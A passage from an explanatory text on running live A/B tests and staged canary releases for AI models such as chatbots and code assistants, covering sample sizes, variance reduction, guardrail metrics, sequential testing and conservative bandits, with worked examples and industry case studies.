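Comparing people who happen to use a feature with people who don't can be very misleading. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, give an example adapted from the standard textbook, Kohavi, Tang and Xu's *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020). Microsoft Office 365 subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. Heavy users see more errors because they use the software more, and they also rarely cancel, so the correlation does not mean that errors keep people subscribed.

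Random assignment removes links of this kind. If the hypothetical airline tosses a coin for each customer, every customer is equally likely to end up in either arm, including heavy users, impatient users and people who differ in ways the airline has never measured. The arms will still differ somewhat by chance, but the airline can use statistics to estimate how large such differences are likely to be. If the outcomes differ by much more than that, the model is the likely cause. Both arms have to run at the same time. If the airline used its old chatbot in June and its new one in July, a strike in July could make the new one look worse.

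### Planning the experiment

Suppose the airline wants to replace the chatbot that handles complaints. It writes down a plan before it starts:

| Decision | The airline's choice |
|---|---|
| Unit of assignment | The customer, who keeps the same chatbot throughout |
| Main metric | Share of customers who reopen a complaint within 14 days |
| Guardrail metrics | Requests for a human, waiting time, refunds paid in error |
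| Duration | Four full weeks, then 14 days for the last complaints to reopen |
| Decision rule | Release if the main metric improves significantly and every guardrail passes |

If the airline assigned each message separately, a customer might use both chatbots during one dispute, and nobody could tell which one caused the complaint to reopen. Because the airline assigns customers, it also has to analyse the results by customer, counting someone who reopens five complaints as one case. Websites without logins often assign browser cookies instead of people, so someone with a phone and a laptop can end up in both arms.

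Kohavi and Longbotham advise choosing a single main metric that a team can measure within about two weeks and that predicts long-term benefit. The team should choose it in advance, because most ideas fail and a team with dozens of metrics can usually find one that improved by chance. At Microsoft, only a third of the ideas tested improved the metrics they were meant to improve.

Guardrail metrics detect side effects. When Bing added extra links to its ads, revenue rose but pages loaded more slowly and measures of user engagement fell. Bing's team compensated by showing fewer ads, which left users no worse off, and the links still raised revenue by tens of millions of dollars a year. Such side effects are common. According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, the company's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent declines in secondary metrics, and only about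 12% of its A/B tests end with the release of an improvement.

An experiment should run for whole weeks, because people who complain at weekends may differ from those who complain on weekdays. Stopping as soon as the result looks good produces false alarms, which the next section covers.

### How many users it takes

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a simple rule for the number of users in each arm:

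n = 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest change the team wants to detect, and σ² is the variance of the metric between users. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ, and the factor of 2 accounts for sampling error in both arms.

If 5% of the airline's customers reopen a complaint, σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. To detect a change from 5% to 5.25%, the airline needs:

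n = 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0025² = 121,600 customers per arm

With 10,000 complaining customers a day, filling both arms would take nearly 25 days, which the airline rounds up to four weeks. Detecting a change half as large would require four times as many customers.

Kohavi and colleagues say that a 5% relative improvement, such as this gain of a quarter of a percentage point, is a large win online. In thousands of experiments at Bing, the effect was rarely above 0.3%.

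Small experiments miss such effects, and when they do produce a significant result, it is usually a large exaggeration. Kohavi and colleagues re-examined a published claim that rounding the corners of buttons on a website raised the click rate by 55%, from 7.2% to 11.2%. The experiment had only 919 visits, so a difference had to reach about 3.3 percentage points, or 46% of the original rate, to be statistically significant. The researchers repeated the test on three websites with 1.9 million to 2.9 million users each. The estimated gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant.

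A team can sometimes run an experiment with fewer users by analysing only those whom the change could affect. If the airline's old and new chatbots would give the same reply to 90% of customers, including those customers adds noise and dilutes the effect tenfold. The experiment then needs 100 times as many customers as the formula gives for the affected group. If the airline analyses only affected customers, the experiment needs ten times as many rather than 100, because one customer in ten is affected. The airline must identify affected customers in the same way in both arms, for example by running both chatbots on every first message and showing the customer only one reply.

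### Using earlier data to reduce noise

Some customers contact the airline every week and others once a year, whichever chatbot they get. A method called CUPED, short for "Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data", subtracts the part of this variation that each customer's earlier behaviour predicts. Deng, Hagar and colleagues (2023), in *From Augmentation to Decomposition*, describe its spread to major experimentation platforms since 2013. For a metric Y and the same customers' earlier behaviour X, the simplest version is:

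adjusted difference = (average Y in treatment − average Y in control) − θ × (average X in treatment − average X in control)

θ = covariance of X and Y / variance of X

Suppose customers in the treatment arm contacted the airline 2.01 times on average in the month before the experiment, and those in the control arm 2.00 times. The new chatbot was not yet running, so this difference is due to chance. During the experiment the averages are 1.98 and 2.00. If θ is 0.6, the adjusted difference is −0.02 − 0.6 × 0.01 = −0.026, a slightly larger improvement than the raw difference of −0.02.

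The adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. A correlation of 0.7 would cut the 121,600 customers per arm to about 62,000. A correlation of 0.2, which is more realistic for a rare event like reopening a complaint, would cut the number by only 4%. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) points out that many experiments have no earlier data, or only data that do not correlate with the metric. New customers, for example, have no earlier data. X must be measured before the experiment, because adjusting for something the new chatbot has changed would remove part of the chatbot's effect.

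Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* that several companies estimate a single θ from all users together. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, this more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments. Such an increase can occur when the treatment changes how strongly earlier behaviour predicts later behaviour. Estimating a separate θ for each arm avoids the problem in large samples. ByteDance's platform has adopted the researchers' recommended methods.

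### Checking the split

If the airline plans to divide customers equally, the two arms should be nearly the same size. A larger imbalance than chance would produce is a sample ratio mismatch. For an equal split, the test is:

z = (n₁ − n₂) / √(n₁ + n₂)

If an experiment meant to split customers equally ends with 123,000 in one arm and 120,200 in the other, the z-score for the imbalance is 2,800 / 493, or 5.7. Chance would produce an imbalance that large less than once in ten million experiments, even though the arms may look balanced.

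The missing customers are unlikely to be typical. If the new chatbot is slow to load, some people may leave before the system records that they took part. The customers who remain in that arm are then more patient than those in the other, so the two groups are no longer comparable. Collecting more data does not fix this, so the airline has to find the cause and run the experiment again.

Kohavi and colleagues describe a Wikimedia Foundation test in which rounding the corners of a donation box seemed to cut donations by 15%. The staff thought this implausible and asked a statistician to look. A fault had made the treatment group's share of the data fluctuate between 50% and 100% during the test.

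Teams can also check the whole system with an A/A test, which assigns people to two arms but gives both the same model. About 5% of such tests should show a "significant" difference at the usual threshold. If many more do, something is wrong with the assignment or the analysis.

### Showing that a guardrail has held

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that a guardrail metric has not worsened by more than the team would tolerate. The team sets this limit, called the margin, first, and the guardrail passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of it. A common mistake is to pass a guardrail because it did not worsen significantly. An experiment with ten users would almost always meet that standard, because it has too little data to detect most changes.

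Suppose 20% of the airline's customers ask for a human, and the airline would accept a rise of up to 0.5 percentage points. With 121,600 customers per arm, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points:

| Measured change | 95% interval | Significant rise? | Guardrail passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 points | −0.22 to +0.42 | No | Yes |
| +0.25 points | −0.07 to +0.57 | No | No |
| +0.60 points | +0.28 to +0.92 | Yes | No |

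The sample-size rule still applies, with the tolerated worsening in place of δ. Here it gives 16 × 0.16 / 0.005² = 102,400 customers per arm, so the experiment is large enough to give the new chatbot an 80% chance of passing if it makes no difference. But with five independent guardrails, each with that chance, such a chatbot would pass all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵). A team that wants firm evidence on many guardrails needs a larger experiment, wider margins or fewer guardrails.

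### Interleaving for ranked results

Search engines and recommendation systems produce ranked lists, which allow a more sensitive comparison called interleaving. The lists from two models are merged, and every user sees the result. One common method builds the merged list in rounds. In each round, a coin toss decides which model goes first, and each model adds its highest-ranked item that is not yet on the list.

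Suppose the airline's old model ranks help articles A, B, C, D and its new one ranks them C, A, E, B. The new model wins the first toss and picks C, then the old one picks A. The old model wins the second toss and picks B, and the new one picks E, because C and A are already on the list. The customer sees C, A, B, E, and a click on C or E counts for the new model. If the new model gets more clicks in 340 searches and the old one in 260, the new model is clearly ahead, because two equally good models would produce a gap that wide only about once in a thousand times.

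Interleaving usually needs far fewer users than an A/B test because each customer judges both models at once, so differences between customers largely cancel out. It shows which ranking attracts more clicks, but not whether customers solve their problems or return. It also hides differences in speed, because the page has to wait for both models.

*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane and colleagues, 2026) reports an A/B test at QuintoAndar, a Latin American housing marketplace, that ran from 7 April to 8 May 2026. The company randomly divided users of its home-finding assistant into two equal groups. For one group, a language model reordered the homes retrieved by the search system. Clicks rose by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%, even though responses took 4.2 seconds longer on average. Both gains were statistically significant, although the paper gives no confidence intervals.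 The increase in visits is the more convincing result because arranging to see a home takes much more commitment than clicking.

### The GitHub Copilot experiments

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. Its suggestions used to come from three models: one completed text at the cursor, one proposed edits within a few lines of it, and one proposed edits farther away. The editor called them in a fixed order and could make four calls for one suggestion. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, describes how they replaced all three with a single model, using live experiments to choose between candidates.

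For each experiment, the team drew a new random sample of people who used the standard version of Microsoft's editor, VS Code, and split them equally between the arms. Most ran for at least seven days, some for 14 and the shortest for five. None had a sample ratio mismatch. The team set target metrics in advance, such as the time before a suggestion appeared. The guardrail metrics included how many suggestions each user accepted, dismissed or ignored, and how many accepted characters were still in the code 30 seconds and five minutes later.

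A candidate had to achieve its intended gain without a statistically significant decline in any guardrail. The team did not consider this sufficient, so it also looked at the width of the confidence intervals and the opinions of colleagues who had tried the candidate. In the second round, two candidates met the numerical criteria, but further testing showed that they made suggestions too often, put new lines in the wrong place and duplicated code. The team wrote 19 must-pass cases to catch such failures and added corrected examples to the training data.

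In the first phase, one model took over both kinds of edit while the completion model stayed in place. In the second, the team tried switching off the completion model and using the merged model for everything. Accepted suggestions per user fell by 22%, and characters kept after 30 seconds fell by 19%. The suggestions seemed too short, so the team trained the model further on completions. The extra data included 908 incomplete suggestions that a language model had rewritten as complete ones, and a new grader penalised unfinished code during training.

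The table shows the results for the models that the team eventually chose. The first column compares the merged editing model and the completion model with the original three models. The other two columns compare the single model with the system chosen in the first phase.

| Change per user, with 95% margin | First phase | Second phase, model only | Second phase, model and editor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
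| Time before a suggestion appears | −6.8% ± 2.0 | −10.8% ± 1.6 | −11.0% ± 1.1 |
| Accepted suggestions | −2.6% ± 9.4 | +2.9% ± 7.5 | +4.4% ± 7.4 |
| Dismissed suggestions | +16.0% ± 19.1 | +12.2% ± 12.2 | −10.1% ± 9.9 |
| Characters kept after 30 seconds | +2.9% ± 9.1 | −13.3% ± 7.5 | −3.3% ± 5.7 |

On its own, the new single model was faster, but people dismissed more of its suggestions and kept less of its code. This was partly because the editor could show an ignored suggestion again in a different form when the user moved the cursor. The team tested a fix by giving both arms the same model and changing only this behaviour. Dismissals fell by 22.4%, although suggestions took 4.3% longer to appear. Another experiment showed that displaying a long suggestion gradually, as it arrived, increased acceptances.

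The team kept a deliberate delay of 200 milliseconds before stored suggestions appeared, although removing it cut the average waiting time by 8.9%. Removing the delay did not significantly improve any measure of quality or engagement, and the estimated change in dismissals was +14% ± 26%, so a large increase was possible.

The evidence is very strong that the new system is faster, but weak that people dismiss fewer suggestions. The p-value for dismissals was 0.045, and with 12 metrics in the experiment a cautious threshold would be 0.05/12, or about 0.004. The team also tested 24 candidates over the two phases and reported the winners' effects from the same experiments it had used to choose them. This exaggerates the effects, just as searching for the worst slice exaggerates how bad that slice is. A fresh experiment on the chosen model would give a fairer estimate.

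The guardrail results are also compatible with real losses. In the first phase, the interval for dismissals ran from −3% to +35%. The report acknowledges that a non-significant result does not establish equivalence, and a non-inferiority test with any reasonable margin would have failed. Narrowing that interval to ±5 points would take about 15 times as many users. In the second phase, the team could not rule out a 9% loss of kept characters.

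Small losses can also build up over several releases, because the winner of one experiment becomes the control in the next. Microsoft's team never compared the final system with the original three models. A team can detect such a buildup by keeping a small random group of users on the old system for several months.

### A support assistant at Airbnb

The Copilot experiments could measure whether people kept the code they accepted, but customer support has no such immediate sign of success. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new support assistant at Airbnb. It uses a large model to decide what to do and a smaller one to write the reply, whereas the old assistant used one model for both.

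In an A/B test on a small share of users, the proportion of replies that the researchers class as "hard" escalations to a human fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, and "soft" escalations fell from 9.6% to 2.5%. But the number of conversations passed to human staff stayed roughly the same. The share of customers who solved their problem without a human rose by 5.1 percentage points (interval −2 to +12).

The test therefore shows clearly that the assistant's replies changed, but not that customers were better off. The margin of error allows for anything from a decrease of 2 points, which would be a failure, to an increase of 12, which would be excellent. To reduce that margin from 7 points to 2, Airbnb would need about 12 times as many users. It handles millions of support conversations a month, so a larger test should be feasible.

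### When one arm affects the other

An ordinary A/B test assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. This is often false when users share something. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes support experiments in which the same human operators took over difficult conversations from both arms. Sharing operators keeps staffing equal but also lets the arms affect each other.

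Suppose the airline's customers wait ten minutes for a human when everyone has the old chatbot, and would wait six if everyone had the new one, because the new one solves more problems by itself. During an experiment that gives each chatbot to half the customers, those who need a human all join the same queue and wait about eight minutes. The measured difference in waiting time is zero, although releasing the new chatbot to everyone would save four minutes.

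The airline could instead assign whole airports, if each has its own support staff, or switch all customers between chatbots on randomly chosen days. Both methods leave far fewer independent units. With m customers at each airport, and a share r of the variation in outcomes lying between airports, the number of customers needed grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 1,000 customers per airport and r at only 1%, the airline would need about 11 times as many customers.

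Models that learn from their users also connect the two arms of an experiment. If the airline retrains both chatbots every night on feedback from all customers, the old chatbot learns from conversations that the new one handled well. This narrows the gap between them, so the experiment understates the benefit of the new design. The airline can keep each arm's data separate, but then each chatbot learns from less data than it would after a full release. Freezing both chatbots during the test also prevents the problem, but the results then exclude any benefit from learning.

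### Varying outputs and changing models

Randomness in a model's replies does not bias an A/B test, but it adds to σ², so the test needs more users. Differences between trained versions of a model are a bigger concern. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, versions saved at different points in the same training runs passed between 14 and 19 of the 19 must-pass cases, and neighbouring versions could score quite differently. A live experiment therefore provides evidence about the version tested, not about the training method in general, so the airline should release exactly that version. If it rents a model from a supplier, it should make sure the supplier does not update the model during the experiment.

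### Effects that change over time

People may use a new chatbot more at first out of curiosity, or less because they have not yet learned what it can do. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend running an experiment long enough for the effect to settle. The airline can check whether it has settled by plotting the difference between the arms for each week since customers first saw their chatbot. If the benefit falls from 0.5 points to 0.3 and then 0.1, the airline should not report it as an average of 0.3.

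*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in January and February 2024. The company randomly gave about half of 5,940 recently hired customer-service workers an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested replies. Workers used its suggestions more as the weeks passed, so a one-week test would have measured the effect of lighter use.

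The experiment also shows why the choice of metric matters, because a company that looked only at customer ratings would have overestimated what it had achieved. Access to the assistant raised the average rating by 0.042 on a five-point scale, but had no detectable effect on how many customers returned with the same problem within three days. The assistant sped up service and changed how conversations went, but gave workers no new powers to solve problems.

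A short-term metric can even improve because a product has got worse. Kohavi and Longbotham explain that people enter more queries when a search engine gives poor results, so the query count rises until they leave for a competitor. The number of visits per user is a better guide. Fewer messages to the airline's chatbot might mean that it solves problems sooner, or that customers have given up.

### An average gain that hides a loss

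Suppose the airline's new chatbot reduces reopened complaints among English-speaking customers but increases them among Spanish-speaking ones:

| | Share of customers | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Spanish | 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| All | 100% | 5.0% | 4.75% |

The overall improvement is exactly the size the experiment was designed to detect, so the airline would probably release the chatbot. Yet Spanish speakers would reopen a fifth more complaints than before. Only 4,864 of the 121,600 customers in each arm are Spanish speakers, so the experiment has about a 60% chance of detecting their 1-point increase. Raising this chance to 80% would take 190,000 customers per arm, and detecting a change of 0.25 points among them would take 3 million.

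Showing that an effect differs between groups is even harder. If the groups are equal halves of the users, each half's estimated effect has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two has four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many users, and detecting one half that size takes 16 times as many. A team that checks many groups also has to correct for multiple comparisons. The airline could name a few important groups in advance, set a guardrail for each, and include more of their members in the experiment.

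Ni and colleagues report an extreme case of uneven effects. They divided Alibaba's workers into fifths by their ratings before the experiment. Access to the assistant raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth and lowered them by an estimated 0.28 points for the highest-rated fifth. The researchers suggest that the highest-rated workers, who often handled several chats at once, spent more time away from each customer when they used the assistant.

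These estimates may be too large. Workers with very low ratings have often had bad luck, so their ratings tend to rise afterwards even without help, and very high ratings tend to fall. Comparing them with control workers in the same fifth would remove this effect. But the average rating of the lowest-rated workers who had the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98, which is almost exactly the estimated benefit, so the estimate appears to include any natural recovery. If the fourth group's non-significant effect is counted as zero, the five estimates average about +0.16, nearly four times the overall effect of 0.042.

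Repeat contacts are a fairer check, because the researchers did not use them to sort the workers. Repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points for the highest-rated fifth and did not change significantly for the others. This supports the idea that the assistant made the best workers' service worse, but one modestly significant result among five groups is not strong evidence. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its service workers the day after the experiment ended.

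## Limiting harm while a live experiment runs

A randomised experiment gives real users a model that may be worse than the old one. The hypothetical airline's experiment would assign 121,600 customers to a new chatbot over four weeks. If the chatbot has a serious fault, the airline wants to find out after the first few hundred customers, so it starts with a small share of customers and increases that share only while the results remain acceptable.

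### Staged release, step by step

In a canary release, a team serves a new model to a small share of users first and withdraws it if metrics worsen. Netflix releases new versions of its app this way, according to *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022). A tiny random group of users gets the new version, and if errors rise, Netflix halts the release and returns to the old one.

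The airline might proceed like this:

1. Keep the old chatbot running, so that returning to it only means redirecting customers.
2. Write down which measures to watch and what result would stop the release.
3. Randomly assign 1% of customers to the new chatbot, and compare them with a random control group who keep the old one.
4. If a stop condition is met, let software send everyone back to the old chatbot and alert the staff.
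5. Otherwise, widen the share to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50%, checking at each stage.
6. Stay at 50% long enough to measure the chatbot's benefits in a full A/B test, then decide whether to release it to everyone.

The stop conditions depend on how serious each problem is:

| Measure | Stop condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Refund paid to the wrong person | One confirmed case | Immediate return to the old chatbot |
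| Failed replies | Clear evidence of any increase | Automatic return |
| Requests for a human | Clear evidence of a rise above 0.5 points | Automatic return |
| Reopened complaints | Clear evidence of any increase | Staff investigate and decide |

Rolling back to the old model does not undo what the new one has done. If the new chatbot has cancelled bookings, the airline needs a record of each cancellation and a way to reverse it. It could also cap the refunds the chatbot may pay during the early stages. A team can still roll back after a full release, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in 2025, but by then the fault has reached every user.

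In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) propose automatic canaries for AI agents that have already passed offline tests. They work for a company that sells such a system, and the figures in their example are invented.

### How fast to widen

Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, studied this question at LinkedIn when it was running more than 5,000 experiments a year. Teams there typically expanded each experiment to more users in four stages of about six days each. They spent almost as long at 5% of users as at 50%, although they learned much less from the small stages.

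The title stands for speed, quality and risk. The framework divides a release into four phases, each with its own purpose:

| Phase | Purpose | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small shares of users | Limit the damage from a bad change | As short as the risk allows |
| 50% of users | Measure the effect precisely | At least a week |
| Between 50% and 100% (optional) | Check that servers can handle the load | A day or less per stage |
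| A small group kept on the old version (optional) | Learn about long-term effects | Usually over a month |

The second phase uses 50% because an equal split gives the most precise comparison. If a share q of users gets the new model and everyone else is the control group, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to:

1 / [q × (1 − q)]

For a fixed number of users, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of users who get the new model. This factor is 4 at 50% and about 21 at 5%, so the confidence interval at 5% is 2.3 times as wide. Running the experiment longer does little to help. At LinkedIn, one week at 10% was more informative than two weeks at 5%, although most employees who answered a poll expected the opposite. This is probably because many of the second week's visitors had already come in the first.

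Keeping a change at a small share of users can also do more total harm than giving it to a larger share for a shorter time. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that cuts revenue by 1% among the people who get it. Running it for two weeks at 10% of users loses as much revenue as running it for 1.4 days at 100% (14 × 0.10), and the loss is still too small to detect. The company does detect the loss after two days at 50%, when it has lost only as much as in one day at 100%.

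To decide when to widen, the framework calculates the risk of moving to a share q:

risk = |relative change in the metric| × share of users affected × q

The company may widen the experiment if the risk at the larger share of customers is below the limit set for that metric. Suppose the airline's new chatbot raises requests for a human by 4% among the half of its customers who need a chatbot, and the airline will tolerate an overall rise of 0.6%. The risk is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5% if a quarter of customers are given the new chatbot and 1% if half are, so the airline can widen the experiment to 25% but not to 50%.

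The framework sets a minimum value for each of the two shares, because otherwise the formula would give a negligible risk for severe harm to a few people. If the minimum is 10%, a change that triples a bad outcome for one customer in 1,000 has a risk of at least 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2%, even at the smallest stage. Large improvements also count as risks, because an unexpected jump in a metric may come from a fault.

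The true change is unknown, so LinkedIn's software tests each day whether the evidence is strong enough to widen the experiment or stop it. If seven days pass without a clear answer, it recommends widening. Xu and colleagues accepted up to a 20% chance of widening when the risk was too high, but only a 1% chance of holding back a safe change. They explain that LinkedIn had other systems for catching bad experiments quickly. These settings suit a change to a web page better than a chatbot that can cancel flights. With such a chatbot, a lack of evidence after a week would be a reason to wait.

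The researchers replayed the method on 484 past experiments. It would have taken 71% of them to the 50% stage in a median of 12 days, about half the actual time. At the 5% stage, it would have expanded 58% of the experiments to more users after one day, and a full week of data would not have changed any of those decisions. This shows that the method is consistent, but not that it catches harmful changes, because all 484 experiments had already spent at least a week at 50%. The sample therefore excluded any that teams had abandoned earlier because of obvious damage.

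### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

A team watching a canary wants to check the results constantly. But the usual 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the team tests once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Each extra check gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result. The table shows the probability of at least one false alarm when the two models are equally good:

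| Equally spaced checks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Most of these figures come from calculations by Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), reported in the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. Five independent tests at the 5% level would give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). The real figure is lower because each check includes the data from earlier checks, so their results tend to agree. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh point out in *Always Valid Inference* (2015) that, with unlimited data, a team that stops at the first significant result is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

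If a canary release triggers a false alarm, the team withdraws a good model and engineers look for a fault that does not exist. Repeated checking can also make a useless model look like an improvement if the team stops the experiment when the results happen to be favourable.

### Planning a few checks in advance

If a team knows roughly how often it will check, it can use a stricter threshold at every check. Medical researchers have done this for decades. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes a simple table that McPherson published for doctors. In that table, a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten checks keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

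The thresholds do not have to be equal. Two common plans for three checks are:

| Check | Pocock: p-value below | O'Brien–Fleming: p-value below |
|---|---|---|
| After a third of the data | 0.022 | 0.0005 |
| After two-thirds | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| At the end | 0.022 | 0.045 |

The Pocock plan is more likely to stop an experiment early than the O'Brien–Fleming plan, which stops early only for very strong evidence but has a final test almost as sensitive as an ordinary one. Pocock is usually the better choice for a canary, where stopping early prevents harm.

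In *Sequential Analysis*, a Pocock plan with two checks and a 90% chance of detecting the planned effect needs up to 10% more data than a single test, which is a modest increase. On average, it needs 22% less data if the effect is real, because the study often ends at the first check, and 8% more if there is no effect.

### Tests that allow checking at any time

Software can check a canary after every new user, so fixing the number of checks is inconvenient. A sequential test keeps its error rate however often the team looks. Johari and colleagues define an "always valid" p-value as one with this property, for any limit s between 0 and 1:

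P(p-value ≤ s when the team stops) ≤ s, if there is no real difference

This must hold whatever rule the team uses to decide when to stop. One way to achieve it is to keep a running score:

score = average over possible effects of [probability of the data with that effect / probability of the data with no effect]

The team reports a difference when the score reaches 20, which is 1/0.05. The score works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the models are equal. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how often the team checks the score. If the claim is false, the gambler's money tends to grow.

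The same calculation gives a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each observation. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has a margin of 1.96 standard errors. If the possible effects follow a normal distribution, the confidence sequence after n measurements replaces 1.96 with:

√[(1 + n₀/n) × (ln(1 + n/n₀) + 2 × ln 20)]

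The team chooses n₀ in advance to decide when the intervals will be tightest. With n₀ at 1,000:

| Measurements so far | Multiplier in place of 1.96 | Width compared with an ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.2 | 4.2 times |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 1.9 times |
| 8,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 times |
| 100,000 | 3.3 | 1.7 times |

Even at its best, this sequence needs about 2.4 times as many users as an ordinary interval to reach the same margin. A team that only wants a precise final estimate, and can resist checking early, should use the ordinary interval.

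A sequential test finds large effects quickly. The airline planned for 102,400 customers per arm to check that requests for a human had not risen by 0.5 percentage points. If the new chatbot raises them from 20% to 25%, this confidence sequence would typically exclude zero after about 1,600 customers per arm. Johari and colleagues show that when the size of the effect is uncertain, a sequential test can need far fewer users on average than an ordinary test with the same chance of detecting the effect. Their proof assumes a very strict limit on false alarms and a lot of data, so the saving in a typical experiment may be smaller.

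The researchers had ties to Optimizely, an experimentation software company that adopted the method, as *Peeking at A/B Tests* (2017) describes. Adobe's platform also uses confidence sequences. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of them on simulated data and thousands of real experiments.

### Faults that Netflix caught in seconds

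Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, built a sequential test for Netflix's canaries, where engineers had been repeating ordinary tests to catch faults early. To show how repeated testing can cause false alarms, the researchers simulated 100 canaries in which both versions were identical and checked them after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the canaries, while the sequential test raised none.

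Their test compares the whole range of results, because a problem may not show up in the average. If a new version makes videos start slightly faster for most people but much more slowly for those with poor connections, the average delay may not change. For each version, the test estimates the share of videos that start within one second, within two seconds, and so on for every possible time. It draws a band of uncertainty around each version's curve and reports a difference if the bands do not overlap at any point.

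The band extends this far above and below the curve, where α is the permitted error rate:

- **One check:** √[ln(2/α) / (2n)]
- **Any number of checks:** 0.85 × √[(ln(ln(e × n)) + 0.8 × ln(1612/α)) / n]

With 10,000 measurements and α at 5%, the distance is 1.4 percentage points for a single check at a preset time and 2.8 if checks are allowed at any time. The second band is twice as wide, so the test needs about four times as much data to narrow it to the width of the first.

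Netflix has so much data that this drawback hardly matters. In one canary, the test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say the earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. They chose these two cases to illustrate the method, so the times may not be typical.

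A test that stops only when it finds a fault could run forever on a good release, so the researchers added a second rule that ends the canary once the data show that any difference is too small to matter. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* shows that Netflix can also shorten a canary with an adjustment similar to CUPED.

No statistical method can detect a harm before it appears in the data. The airline counts complaints that customers reopen within 14 days, so it will learn little from that count on the first day. To stop a bad release quickly, it also needs to track early warning signs, such as failed replies, abandoned chats and requests for a human.

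### Harms too rare for a canary

Suppose the new chatbot seriously harms one customer in 10,000, perhaps by telling someone to stop taking a medicine before a flight. The chance that a canary contains no such case is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ:

| Customers in the canary | Chance of no case |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | Less than 0.01% |

A canary of 10,000 customers would therefore include no cases of this harm more than a third of the time. If the airline then released the chatbot to 10 million customers, about 1,000 would be harmed. The third row is an example of the rule of three.

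Even if a case occurs, a statistical test will not flag it, because the difference between one case among 10,000 customers and none in the control group is not statistically significant. Someone has to recognise the case as serious. The airline's stop conditions therefore include a single confirmed payment to the wrong person, and staff should read a sample of conversations, chosen partly for signs of danger, during the canary.

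Small groups have the same problem. Only about 400 customers in a canary of 10,000 would be Spanish speakers. A harm that affected one in 1,000 of them would have a 67% chance of not appearing at all.

### Adapting traffic within a loss limit

A staged release usually changes the share of users who get the new option a few times, while a bandit algorithm adjusts it continuously, sending more users to whichever option has done better so far. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because the problem resembles choosing between machines with unknown payouts. An ordinary bandit can cause large losses early on, when it has little data on the new option but often sends users to it.

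Wu, Shariff and colleagues addressed this in *Conservative Bandits* (2016). Their algorithm has to keep total performance, at every moment, above a fixed fraction of what the old option would have achieved:

total expected successes after t users ≥ (1 − α) × t × old success rate

Here α is the largest loss the team will accept. Before trying the new option again, the algorithm calculates the total as if that option's success rate were at the bottom of its confidence interval. If that total meets the limit, it may use the new option. Otherwise it uses the old one, which builds up a margin for later trials.

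Suppose the airline's old chatbot solves 80% of complaints, and the airline will accept a loss of at most 1% of those solutions. Out of 1,000 complaints, the two chatbots together must be expected to solve at least 792. The largest share of customers that the new chatbot can have served is:

share = α × old rate / (old rate − lowest plausible new rate)

| Lowest plausible success rate of the new chatbot | Largest share of customers |
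|---|---|
| 0% (nothing known) | 1% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 78% | 40% |
| 79.2% or more | 100% |

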